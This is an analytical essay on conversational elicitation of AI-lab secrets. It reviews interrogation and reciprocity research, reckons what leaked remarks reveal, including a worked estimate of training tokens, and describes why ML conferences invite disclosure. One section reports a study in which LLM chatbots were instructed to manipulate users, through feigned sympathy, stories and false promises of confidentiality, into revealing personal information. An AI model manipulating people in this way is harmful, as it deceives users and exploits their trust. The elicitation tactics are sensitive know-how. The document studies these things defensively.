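Participants who faced Scharff's tactics underestimated how much new information they had revealed, while those who faced direct questions overestimated it. Oleszkiewicz found both errors in his phone and face-to-face experiments, and May found them too.

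People seem to judge how much they have revealed partly by how much the other person asked for. An engineer who leaves a party feeling interrogated may have said much less than one who enjoyed a chat with someone who knew the field, and the second engineer would have no reason to mention the conversation to anyone at work.

Some of the error may be about what the interviewer already knew. In May's experiment, participants overestimated the interviewer's knowledge, mostly on the facts he had presented as claims. He was guessing at these facts, but participants remembered him as already knowing them. Someone who confirms a guess, believing the interviewer already knows the answer, will not feel that she has revealed anything.

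In the CREST article, Oleszkiewicz also explains why people add information when an interviewer shows knowledge of a subject. An informant who wants to seem cooperative can't just repeat what the interviewer has said, so he has to offer something new. Scientists at a conference are under a similar pressure, though nobody has instructed them to cooperate. If a stranger accurately recites everything public about a company's latest model, the researcher who built it can either agree, which makes for a dull conversation, or add something.

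*Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) tested how an interviewer should introduce what he knows. In two experiments with 60 participants each, an interviewer recited seven general facts about an invented terrorist group before a staged phone call interrupted the conversation. He first told half the participants that he already had most of the important information, and started reciting the facts to the others without any announcement. Participants who heard no announcement credited him with more knowledge and searched less actively for gaps in it. The announcement seems to have worked as a challenge. A collector who shows inside knowledge without boasting about it may therefore be harder to resist than one who boasts, and he also sounds just like a colleague.

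### True claims and false ones

Making a false statement to prompt a correction has less support in the experiments than the tracer story and the agencies' brochures might lead one to expect.

In his face-to-face experiment, Oleszkiewicz compared an interviewer whose claims included the correct answer with one who mixed correct and incorrect claims. The correct claims brought out more new information than either the mixture or the direct approach. May and colleagues compared claims meant to draw a confirmation with claims meant to draw a denial. Both worked better than direct questions, but the claims that invited confirmation hid the interviewer's purpose better and made him seem to know more. Webbink tested whether the answer changed when a single false claim came first, second or last in a series of three.

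If an interviewer is pretending to know everything, a false claim can expose the pretense, because it reveals a gap in his knowledge to an informant who may be looking for one.

That drawback may be smaller at a conference. The researcher who heard that her model took six months to train wasn't looking for gaps, because she didn't know that anyone was collecting information. She also cared about the answer, while the participants in the experiments were correcting errors about a plot they had just been given to study, and probably felt little professional pride in it. If the urge to correct comes from expertise, as DCSA supposes, these experiments leave most of it out. They do show that a true guess can be at least as dangerous as a false one, and people who have learned to watch for provocative mistakes may not be watching for true guesses.

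### How far a laboratory is from a party

One of May and Granhag's experiments had 60 participants, with an average age of about 24. Of these, 49 were women and 58 were students, 42 of them in psychology. The psychology students got course credit and the others got ten euros. Participants had 20 minutes to prepare, and the secret had no value to them after the experiment.

Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. People may reveal an invented secret more readily than a real one that could get them fired. But a participant who knows 24 facts also has much less to reveal than an engineer who has spent two years on a system.

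The bigger difference is that every participant knew the interviewer wanted information. Many had placed the call themselves, and their instructions were to say something but not too much. The experiments therefore measure whether people lose track of what they reveal to someone they know wants information. They can't show how often a target would fail to notice that someone was seeking information, which is the central feature of elicitation. A person who suspects nothing might be easier to draw out, or she might talk about something else, since she has no deal with the police to keep up.

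Field studies could settle some of this, but there are few. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016), the government unit that funded much of the research, acknowledges in its review of the science that most findings come from laboratories. American defence rules forbid research on detainees, even if the researchers only observe.

Police interrogations are easier to study. Meissner, Surmon-Bohr and colleagues, in *Developing an Evidence-Based Perspective on Interrogation*, describe observational research in which suspects cooperated more when the interrogator built a relationship with them. But May points out that it's hard to separate cause from effect in such studies. A humane manner may lead suspects to confess, or interrogators may become friendlier after a confession. Police suspects, like Scharff's pilots, also know they are being questioned.

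### Gifts and self-disclosure

Experiments on reciprocity come closer to ordinary life because the participants weren't playing a role. In *Trick with Treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016), interviewers surveyed more than 1,200 passers-by about computer security and asked for their password. Everyone got a piece of chocolate. About 48% of those who got it just before the password request gave a password, compared with about 30% of those who got it only after the interview.

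This is good evidence that a small gift can make people more willing to disclose plainly private information, even when the request is blunt, though some of the passwords may have been made up. It is weaker evidence for quid pro quo, because a collector who shares a figure also suggests what to say in return, while chocolate only creates an obligation. Quid pro quo in conversation could work better than chocolate, but the experiment can't show that. It is also striking that 30% gave a password before getting anything, in response to a polite question from someone with a clipboard.

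Tamir and Mitchell (2012), in *Disclosing Information About the Self Is Intrinsically Rewarding*, scanned participants' brains and found more activity in regions associated with reward when people shared their own opinions and traits. In another experiment, participants chose which questions to answer, for payments of a few cents that varied with the type of question. They gave up about 17% of what they could have earned in order to answer questions about themselves.

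That fits the advice to collectors to get the target talking about her own part in the work, which flattery does. But the participants were only sharing opinions about themselves, with a few cents at stake, while someone who reveals a secret could lose her career. The result helps explain why someone would rather talk than stay silent. It doesn't show whether she would keep going when she reached something confidential, since many people talk about themselves constantly without mentioning a trade secret.

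### Chatbots as collectors

Chatbots can use some of the same methods. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots to draw personal details out of users and tested them in a randomised trial with 502 participants (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*). They combined four sets of instructions with three freely available large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that produces text) to make 12 chatbots, and each participant talked to one.

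One set of instructions produced an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Another told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information at every turn. A third told it to help first, for instance by suggesting books, and then ask. The last, which the researchers call reciprocal, had it acknowledge the person's feelings, tell short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality while asking for personal details.

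The chatbots with extractive instructions collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. The reciprocal chatbot was the most effective, although Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the helpful one would collect the most. Participants thought the reciprocal chatbot posed little more risk to their privacy than the ordinary one did.

Refusing is probably harder in conversation than on a written form, though the trial didn't compare chatbots with forms. On a form, people can see exactly what someone wants to know and have time to refuse each item. In conversation, whether with a chatbot or at a party, the requests arrive one by one, mixed with things the person wants, and every refusal interrupts a friendly exchange. Participants in the trial perceived little risk, which matches the Scharff experiments, where people who had said more felt that they had said less.

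Still, the participants were sharing their own personal information, which they were free to disclose. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each had already completed at least 500 tasks there. They were probably used to answering strangers' questions, and may have disclosed more readily than most people would. The reciprocal chatbot also combined sympathy, stories and reassurance with practical help, so we can't tell from the trial which of these led people to disclose more.

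The models in the trial were old and small by current standards. The largest was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues found that larger models seemed to extract more information without much change in how people perceived them. If that pattern holds, today's models could be considerably better at it. Building such a chatbot takes little technical expertise, since it needs only written instructions for an existing model. One chatbot could question a thousand engineers if they found it useful, for example because it offered to help them prepare conference talks. The trial didn't examine whether engineers would tell it anything confidential.

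### Techniques without a test

Of the four main techniques in the catalogue, only deliberate false statements have been tested fairly directly, and true claims worked better in the experiments. Pretending to know the answer already, which the FBI calls assumed knowledge, has the best support in the catalogue because it is close to what interviewers using the Scharff technique did. The chocolate and chatbot studies indirectly support quid pro quo.

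Flattery has less evidence behind it than its place at the top of so many lists would suggest. In the Scharff experiments, interviewers showed friendliness by asking how the informant was and expressing some understanding of his situation, but they didn't praise him for infiltrating the group. The good listener technique resembles the reciprocal chatbot's sympathetic replies, though sympathy was only one part of the chatbot's approach.

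The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group's list of practices with scientific support includes a technique similar to moving from general topics to a specific one and then away again. The usual explanation for this technique is about memory, but the group's is that the interrogator moves on so that the subject will think the point was unimportant. Scharff ignored new facts for the same reason.

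None of these experiments tests bracketing, feigned ignorance, professional criticism or questions to outsiders. Bracketing would be the easiest to study, since an experimenter would need only a number, a range and people with a reason to keep the number secret. It might work less well than the brochures imply, because psychologists have known for decades that a suggested figure pulls people's estimates towards it. If a researcher only half remembers how many tokens her company used, a collector who suggests "20 to 40 trillion" may get back a slightly adjusted version of his own guess.

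## What can an AI researcher give away by talking?

A listener can remember a good deal of what an AI company knows without taking notes. But a thief has to copy files to steal a model's weights or the software that runs a large training job. The software is too long to pass on in conversation, and it may fail if the listener gets one character wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a rough idea of what a company may want to protect. Citing competition and safety, it leaves out the model's size and architecture (its internal design), the hardware and compute, how the company assembled the training data, and how it trained the model. Someone who knew all this could summarise it in a couple of minutes.

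### Which secrets survive being spoken

The remarks in this table are invented.

| Secret | What someone could say | What the listener still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing useful | The whole model |
| Code | The idea behind a few important lines | The rest of the program |
| Working method | "We grade every step, not just the final answer." | The details that make it work |
| Key setting | "We had to halve the batch size." | Whether it suits a different model |
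| Data mixture | "About a third of it was code." | The data |
| Failed approach | "We tried that, and it fell apart at scale." | The reason it failed |
| Size of a run | "Twenty thousand chips for ninety days." | The chips |
| Release date | "I can't take any leave until March." | What the company is releasing |
| Project lead | "Ask Maria, it's her project." | What Maria knows |

A release date or the size of a training run is useful to almost anyone, including an investor or a journalist, while a method or a training setting mainly helps someone who already trains large models and can fill in what the speaker left out. A rival lab that hears that a third of the training data was code learns which way to adjust its own data mixture, but it still has to collect and clean the data.

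A collector who learns the name of a project's lead knows whom to approach next, and a recruiter knows whom to hire. The name looks like the most harmless detail to share because colleagues mention each other all the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that friends told him ByteDance had emailed nearly everyone listed on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. The account is second-hand, and recruiting is ordinary business, but it illustrates how a company can use a list of names.

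What a researcher can give away also depends on what she has been told. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a company need to know the implementation details of a given breakthrough, while more need to know the basic idea. If he is right, a collector who meets an employee at random is much more likely to learn the idea than the details.

### What a failure is worth

People may guard a failure less carefully than a success because "We tried that and it failed" sounds like an admission of weakness. A simple model shows how useful that remark could be to a listener.

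Suppose a rival has four ideas for keeping a long training run stable. Exactly one works, and the rival tests them one at a time in random order. Each test uses 2,000 chips for two weeks, which at $2 per chip per hour costs about $1.3 million. On average, the rival needs 2.5 tests to find the idea that works. If an engineer elsewhere lets slip that one of the four failed, the average falls to two. Her remark saves the rival an average of half a test, or about $670,000 and a week.

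If she says which idea worked, the rival needs only one test to confirm it. That saves 1.5 tests, or about $2 million and three weeks. In this model, the saving from hearing about the success grows with the length of the list, while hearing about a failure always saves half a test.

Half a test is the average saving, but a rival that was about to test the failed idea next saves a full test. If the idea fails only on large models, the test that reveals this may also cost far more than the one in the example.

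News of a failure can also mislead, since an idea may fail for one team because of a bug or a bad setting. Aschenbrenner illustrates the harm this can do with a story from the Second World War. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements in the United States suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly did. A few months later in Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project had no other result to check his against and pursued heavy water instead.

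Aschenbrenner says the Germans' mistaken measurement of graphite ultimately doomed their weapons effort. That seems too much to blame on one measurement, but Fermi could still have given them a valuable correction with the two words "graphite works".

### From three remarks to a training set

Aggregation can produce a figure that none of the speakers mentioned. Suppose a collector talks to three employees of the same company during a conference. The first complains about how often something breaks when you have 20,000 chips. The second says the run took 90 days. The third compares the new model with a published one in a way that implies it has about 200 billion active parameters, which are the ones a model uses for each token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.)

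The collector needs one more number, the speed of the chips. If he knows what type they are, he can look up their maximum speed and guess how much of it a large run achieves in practice. Say he settles on 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the compute is:

20,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

To get from compute to data, he can use a standard approximation, C = 6ND. C is the compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the same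 formula in the other direction, to estimate compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The collector rearranges it:

D = C ÷ 6N = 6.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹³

That is about 52 trillion tokens, or about 260 per active parameter, although nobody mentioned data. A ratio that high suggests the company chose to train a relatively small model for a long time, perhaps because a small model is cheaper to serve to customers.

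The estimate assumes that all 20,000 chips worked on this run for the full 90 days, that the run consisted only of pretraining, and that the three employees were talking about the same model. The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in one input produces a similar percentage error in the token count. If there were 10% fewer chips, the model processed 10% fewer tokens. Overestimating the parameter count N makes the token estimate too low, because the formula divides by N.

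| If the truth was different | Estimate becomes |
|---|---|
| Everything as the collector assumed | 52 trillion tokens |
| The chips stood idle for two of the 90 days' weeks | 44 trillion |
| The model has 250 billion active parameters | 41 trillion |
| Each chip managed 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | 39 trillion |
| The model read all its data twice | 26 trillion different tokens |

Independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose the collector could be wrong by about 10% on the chips, 5% on the days, and 25% on both the speed and the parameters. If these errors are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of about 37%, so the true figure is probably between 38 and 71 trillion tokens. If all four errors were in the same direction, it could be as low as 29 trillion or as high as 94 trillion. The compute figure is more reliable, with an error of about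 27%, because it doesn't depend on the parameters.

This is still a wide range, but the collector can try to narrow it by using bracketing on a fourth employee. He will sound to her like someone who has already heard the number.

### The GPT-4 rumours

Details of GPT-4's design leaked, though outsiders can't say how much of this happened in conversation. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without disclosing its size or design. On 20 June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model". He was describing a mixture of experts, a model that contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them.

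Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta and co-founded the AI software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same. He guessed that "info like this is passed around" but that nobody wanted to say it out loud, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), which reproduces his post. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, had given a hint the day before but never explicitly confirmed the design.

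Patel and Wong (2023) published a much more detailed account on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for subscribers to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They said they had gathered information "from many sources". The details soon leaked onto Twitter. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts handling any given token. The summary also put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at around $63 million.

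The origin of these public claims was not disclosed. Hotz named no source, and neither he nor Chintala worked at OpenAI. Patel and Wong didn't identify any sources in the public part of their report, and OpenAI made no statement when the rumours appeared. The information could have come from an employee at a party, a supplier, a document or a former colleague, and some of it could have been informed guesswork. Chintala's remark is the best evidence that people were passing it on by word of mouth, but it doesn't show that anyone elicited it or that the first person to pass it on was talking carelessly.

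The two accounts also describe different designs, although their totals nearly match. Eight experts of 220 billion parameters make 1.76 trillion, and 16 experts of 111 billion make 1.78 trillion. Two experts of 111 billion together have 222 billion parameters, which is close to Hotz's figure for one. One explanation is that both accounts go back to the same facts and someone garbled the number of experts. In that case they do not independently confirm each other, and Chintala's "I might have heard the same" may not be independent confirmation either.

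The difference would affect an estimate of the training compute. With two experts active, the formula C = 6ND gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for 13 trillion tokens, not counting the parts of the model that every token passes through. Someone who had heard only the total of 1.8 trillion parameters, and assumed all of them were active, would get an answer about eight times too high.

Hotz said on the podcast that when a company is secretive, it's because it's "hiding something that's not that cool". Patel and Wong admired OpenAI's engineering but thought the company was keeping the design private because others could replicate it. According to The Decoder, the mixture of experts was a nearly 30-year-old idea that Google had already used in a language model. So if the rumours were true, competitors learned little about the method itself, but they did learn that the leading company had chosen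 it and got it to work at that size. That would have been useful to a team still choosing between designs.

### How much is a leaked idea worth?

Aschenbrenner thinks such leaks could decide which country leads in AI. He wrote in 2024 that nobody needs a dramatic espionage operation to get American companies' algorithmic secrets: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He says many of the important ones could be explained in a short conversation. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, and that American companies could build a lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their methods secret.

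In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. A few lines of code can be worth that much to a company if, for example, they make a $1 billion training run 10% cheaper.

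Both men knew such secrets firsthand, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But both were also arguing for more government help with security, and neither described a conversation in which a secret got out. Amodei was talking about industrial espionage in general and didn't mention parties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also treats algorithmic secrets as important and says that companies probably neglect protecting them more than they neglect protecting model weights.

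Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 depends heavily on how long the advantage has to build up. At the rate of progress he estimates, a tenfold advantage takes two years and a hundredfold advantage takes four. A secret that rivals would work out themselves in three months is worth far less.

There is also evidence that compute matters more than secrets at the top of the field. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and tried to separate the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, and each company's own advantages. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. In their comparison of Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.5, additional compute accounts for more than the entire improvement. They estimate that the difference in the two companies' general know-how was equivalent to only a 2.4-fold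 increase in compute, while GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2.

Other results from Mertens and colleagues are stronger evidence that secrets matter, and they conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. Company-specific advantages explain 14–18% of the differences in performance, and some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. But even among models from the same company, there was a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Knowing all of a company's methods evidently doesn't guarantee a good result, although some of this variation may reflect newer methods that only the later models used.

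The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it relies on outside estimates of the training figures for the large proprietary models. It also measures how well models perform, not what anyone would pay for a method. A trick that makes training 2.4 times as efficient accounts for little of a 5,000-fold increase, but it would still cut the cost of the next run by more than half.

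A listener also needs people who can use what he hears. Patel and Wong counted OpenAI's engineering talent and large user base among its most durable advantages, and a listener can't acquire either through conversation. But expertise can spread through hiring. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but don't stop methods and unwritten expertise from spreading when researchers change jobs. A company that hires an engineer gets her judgement about hundreds of small choices, of which a ten-minute conversation would reveal only one or two.

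### How fast methods spread anyway

A leaked idea is worth less if rivals would soon have learned it anyway from a paper, a new employee or their own experiments. How quickly that happens is hard to measure because companies don't announce when they adopt someone else's unpublished method. The usual substitute is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the important releases he lists since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

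Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

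Even the longer periods imply that secrets are worth far less than Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei said in the same interview that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, 93 days of progress is worth about 1.4 times as much compute, and nine months is worth about 2.8 times.

That calculation treats the whole lag as a lag in knowledge, but part of it may come from having fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a company with little compute can keep up by improving its own algorithms and data faster, copying the leaders' innovations, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Training on a rival's output can raise a model's score without anyone learning how the rival trained its model. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier,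 so a method may stay secret for much longer than the lag suggests.

A short lag doesn't settle the dispute either, because it fits both views. The secrets may not matter much. *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes that view because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. Or the secrets may matter a great deal and leak all the time. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the leading American companies would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked at once. By Raschka's measure, they haven't, which could mean that the prediction was wrong or that many secrets leaked.

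*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests how both explanations could be partly right. It says that information about improvements seems to get out quickly, and that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information about how they work. A skilled team that hears only that something is possible may work out the rest itself. If so, the leak and the independent discovery are parts of the same process, and even the team would struggle to say how much the hint had helped.

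*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the lag could also grow because leading companies may keep their innovations from spreading. It still predicts that others will catch up in the long run, as long as the field shares some progress.

The Redwood Research post gives the only estimate here of how much inside knowledge helps someone who already hears the gossip. Its author guesses that private information from an AI company is about as helpful as all the semi-public information, including rumours, from two and a half months in the future. The median answer from AI company staff the author asked was similar. This is an informal guess about what would help a safety researcher, and a competitor might gain more.

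If a secret is valuable mostly because it gives a lab a few months' lead, its age matters more than how impressive it sounds. A method in a model that has been on sale since the spring may already be common knowledge among rivals. A method that a team chose last week for a model due out next year could save rivals most of a year's work, and it is probably also what the researcher would most like to talk about.

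## Why are machine-learning events suited to elicitation?

Large machine-learning conferences bring together thousands of people who build AI models, along with competitors, recruiters, investors and reporters. Everyone expects to talk about work. The research on display is usually months old, so a collector who wants a method a team chose last week has to get it from conversation.

### Who attends

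The largest of these events is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which reports about 26,400 registrants for 2025, about 24,500 of them in San Diego, compared with 1,354 in 2010. The 2025 total is approximate, since the figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online attendance add up to about 27,300, and two attendees who wrote about the week put it at 29,000.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew even faster. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 in-person attendees when the conference opened in Seoul in July 2026, and general registration had sold out for the first time.

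| Year | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,008 | 2,429 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 6,483 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 7,921 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 9,095 |
| 2025 | about 26,400 | over 8,000 |
| 2026 | starts 6 December | 22,789 at opening |

The ICML totals include online attendance, as does the 2025 total for NeurIPS.

The main NeurIPS 2026 conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, and smaller ones run in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). *NeurIPS 2026 (Atlanta)* (2026), an events page from the data-storage company VDURA, lists attendance in Atlanta as about 8,000, and the company gives the same figure for Paris. These figures are weak evidence because VDURA says only that it checked the dates and locations.

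The organisers guarantee one place for each accepted paper and reserve others for workshop contributors and volunteers, according to their registration guide. Members of the public can take the rest, first come, first served. A collector who registers early can therefore attend without a paper or a job in the field.

### A day at the conference

Suppose the researcher who let slip the eleven-week training run is presenting a poster at NeurIPS. She is fictional, but the conference arrangements she encounters are real, and most are from San Diego in 2025 or Sydney in 2026.

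To collect a badge at NeurIPS in Sydney, an attendee needs a registration code and "a picture ID such as drivers license or credit card". According to NeurIPS's *Registration Instructions*, the badge shows the name and institution from the attendee's own profile. Students may have to prove that they are students, but the instructions mention no check on anyone else's employer. A badge is therefore poor evidence of where a stranger works, though it is fair evidence of their name.

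At a poster session, a researcher stands beside a summary of her public paper and explains it to anyone with a badge who asks. Most of the research at NeurIPS is half a year out of date because publishing takes so long, according to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (boristhebrave, 2025), an account by a newcomer to an AI research company. She has kept working since she submitted the paper, so a visitor can naturally ask what she has tried since, and her answer may include unpublished work. NeurIPS streams its talks but not its poster sessions or socials, so her employer can't check later what she said.

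Poster halls are also loud and crowded. Hugo Larochelle, a NeurIPS board member, tends to avoid them because it is hard to hear, according to *Nobody is talking about a bubble at the world’s biggest AI research* (Hemmadi, 2025). A collector who wants more than a sentence or two will probably suggest going somewhere quieter.

Attendees often invite strangers to get in touch. akkikiki (2025), a language researcher, searched social media for such invitations and arranged to meet several of the people who had posted them in the hallways. These one-to-one conversations were more informative than the presentations. In one, an author explained their paper and added behind-the-scenes stories, which akkikiki declined to publish because they were not public.

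This is the most direct evidence here that conference conversations bring out unpublished information. A friendly message and an interest in the paper were enough to hear the stories, though they may not have been sensitive and the author may have been happy to share them.

In the sponsors' hall, our researcher meets company staff whose job is to talk to strangers. They usually talk about jobs. boristhebrave found stalls offering puzzles, snacks and coffee made by robots. About half the companies there were in finance, and the rest included leading AI companies and growing startups. Attendees can scan each other's badges to save contact details, so a collector can leave with a list of people to write to.

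NeurIPS (2025) listed eight official socials in San Diego, on subjects including learning theory, neuroscience and the use of AI in peer review. The Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute planned one with a 30-minute panel and a few questions, followed by mingling with drinks and snacks. Guests need a conference registration for that day. Many of the conversations are about careers or published research, but a collector can learn from the programme which specialists will be in which room.

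Company mixers put fewer limits on the conversation. Poolside, which builds AI models, invited guests in San Diego to "unscripted conversations" with its engineers about "experiments, failures, and breakthroughs". It also offered to explain, over cocktails, how it approaches large-scale training. Poolside reviewed every registration before confirming it.

A company that advertises such an evening has presumably decided what its engineers may say, and being open helps it recruit. The guests have no such permission from their own employers. If a Poolside engineer tells our researcher about a failed training run, she may describe one of her own failures in return, an unplanned quid pro quo.

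Admission to a mixer can be more informal. In *Live from NeurIPS*, circecular describes waiting in a crowd outside a bar where the AI company Cartesia was holding a mixer, while Albert Gu, one of its founders, pointed out the people he wanted let in. Guests at George Hotz's company, comma.ai, had to solve an online hacking puzzle to get in. Neither method establishes who a guest works for.

A yacht party may check identity more strictly than any other event that day. Model Ship (2025) invited founders, researchers and investors to an evening cruise and required photo ID and a personal code to board. About 200 people went, according to *Google’s rise, RL mania, and a party boat*, a survey of attendees by the newsletter Sources. Anyone could request an invitation, and the organisers chose whom to admit. SAIL, which hosts the cruises, lists them again for Sydney in 2026.

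That check keeps out gatecrashers, but not competitors or their investors, who are among the people the party is for. The host reviews guests for how interesting they are, not for what they might do with a secret. The check may even make guests less careful, since they can reasonably assume that somebody has vetted everyone on board.

Other parties have too many guests for anyone to know them all. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, complained to Sources about invitations to parties with "like 750 people in a house". More than 2,500 people registered for a party given by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody took names at the door of a party that the French company Mistral threw during NeurIPS 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Reflections from NeurIPS, The World’s Premier AI Conference*.

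Almost anyone can hold an event during conference week. In 2026, ICML warned that it had no official satellite meetings, and that it didn't organise or endorse events calling themselves "ICML satellites" unless its website listed them. Hosting would let a collector choose the guests, the subject and the drinks.

The same people also meet outside conference season, especially around San Francisco, where Aschenbrenner said a spy need only go to a party. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped organise Model Ship, told Sources that the talk in San Diego about which companies were ahead felt like an export of recent San Francisco gossip. His remark only partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim, because it was about the companies' reputations and not their training methods.

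Roon said of the week that "you can learn more from twitter than from literally being there". If that is right, much of what a collector hears at these parties is already online, and he would have to listen to a lot of useless talk to find the rest.

### Job conversations

Recruiting gives people a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions. At NeurIPS 2023, many doctoral students came hoping for jobs that could pay more than $500,000 a year, Semafor reported, and Chinese technology companies and Wall Street trading firms were among the most visible recruiters.

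By 2026 the recruiting had spread beyond the booths. Leiphone's *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report from Seoul, describes several large companies holding dinners on the same evening for paper authors, technical leaders and personnel staff. Kuaishou, a video company, planned a dinner cruise on the Han River. Ant Group, a payments company, took over a café near the venue for conversations with no agenda. Leiphone says companies once used their booths mostly for publicity and collecting CVs, but now send technical leaders to meet candidates.

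Those leaders can understand technical answers that a personnel officer may not. They also need such answers, because a paper may have dozens of authors and an interviewer has to ask which part the candidate did, what she tried first and why she gave it up. He may also ask how she knew that a method would still work on a larger model. These questions are good for judging an engineer, but a competitor would ask nearly the same ones to learn her employer's methods. Leiphone doesn't report anyone seeking secrets at these events, and an honest interviewer may not notice when an answer reveals too much.

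The candidate has strong reasons to answer fully. She wants to impress him, and "I can't discuss that" may sound as if she had little to do with the work. Most students at the conference can talk freely because they expect to publish what they did. But if someone already works at an AI company and is thinking of leaving, her best work may be secret, and she can't easily ask her manager which parts she may describe to a rival.

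Candidates can draw information out of recruiters too. Anyone considering a job may reasonably ask how many chips each researcher gets, what the team is building and when it will be finished. A recruiter competing for a candidate has an incentive to answer in detail.

NeurIPS also lets attendees tick a box to tell sponsors that they are job hunting, which shares their profile with the sponsors. This is useful to students, but it would also help a collector at a sponsoring company choose whom to approach.

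### What makes people more likely to talk

Attendees' accounts show that machine-learning events have many of the conditions thought to encourage disclosure. The accounts contain much less evidence that these conditions cause people to reveal company secrets, so that conclusion is mostly inference.

The best-supported reason is that attendees are in the habit of explaining their work. Poster sessions depend on this habit, and in akkikiki's account people also shared unpublished details in private. People at the conference were surprisingly willing to give their time to someone who wasn't famous. Employees of secretive companies probably also want to explain their work, but they may be more practised at holding back. boristhebrave, who follows game development, found the big game studios "pretty tight lipped" about their technology, so evidently a whole industry can attend the conference without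 adopting its openness.

Knowing things also brings status. circecular writes that people at NeurIPS worked out each other's affiliations before they knew each other's faces, partly to decide who was worth meeting. Investors advertised "high-signal" gatherings, where every guest was supposed to be worth hearing. When hosts choose guests for what they know, guests have a reason to show what they know. Some may offer secrets for this purpose, but that is a guess, since an informed opinion or gossip about another company would often work as well.

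People at these events may have friends who now work for competitors. Two of boristhebrave's former employers had stalls in the exhibition hall, and circecular met two men at an investors' event who hadn't seen each other since high school, 11 years earlier. People are probably less guarded with an old colleague than with a stranger, and even a colleague who isn't trying to collect information may repeat it to someone at his own company. Neither account reports a leak between friends.

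Alcohol is also easy to document. Poolside served cocktails, Mistral provided beer, and circecular drank prosecco at a startup's happy hour. Counterintelligence agencies treat alcohol as a risk, but nobody in these accounts connects it to a disclosure. It could also be hard to learn the details of a training method at a very loud party with a lot to drink.

Tiredness may also make attendees more susceptible to elicitation. boristhebrave had a journey of about 16 hours, jet lag and two illnesses, then met "some of the smartest people in the world", who expected opinions on new research. But tired people may also go to bed early, which would leave less time for elicitation.

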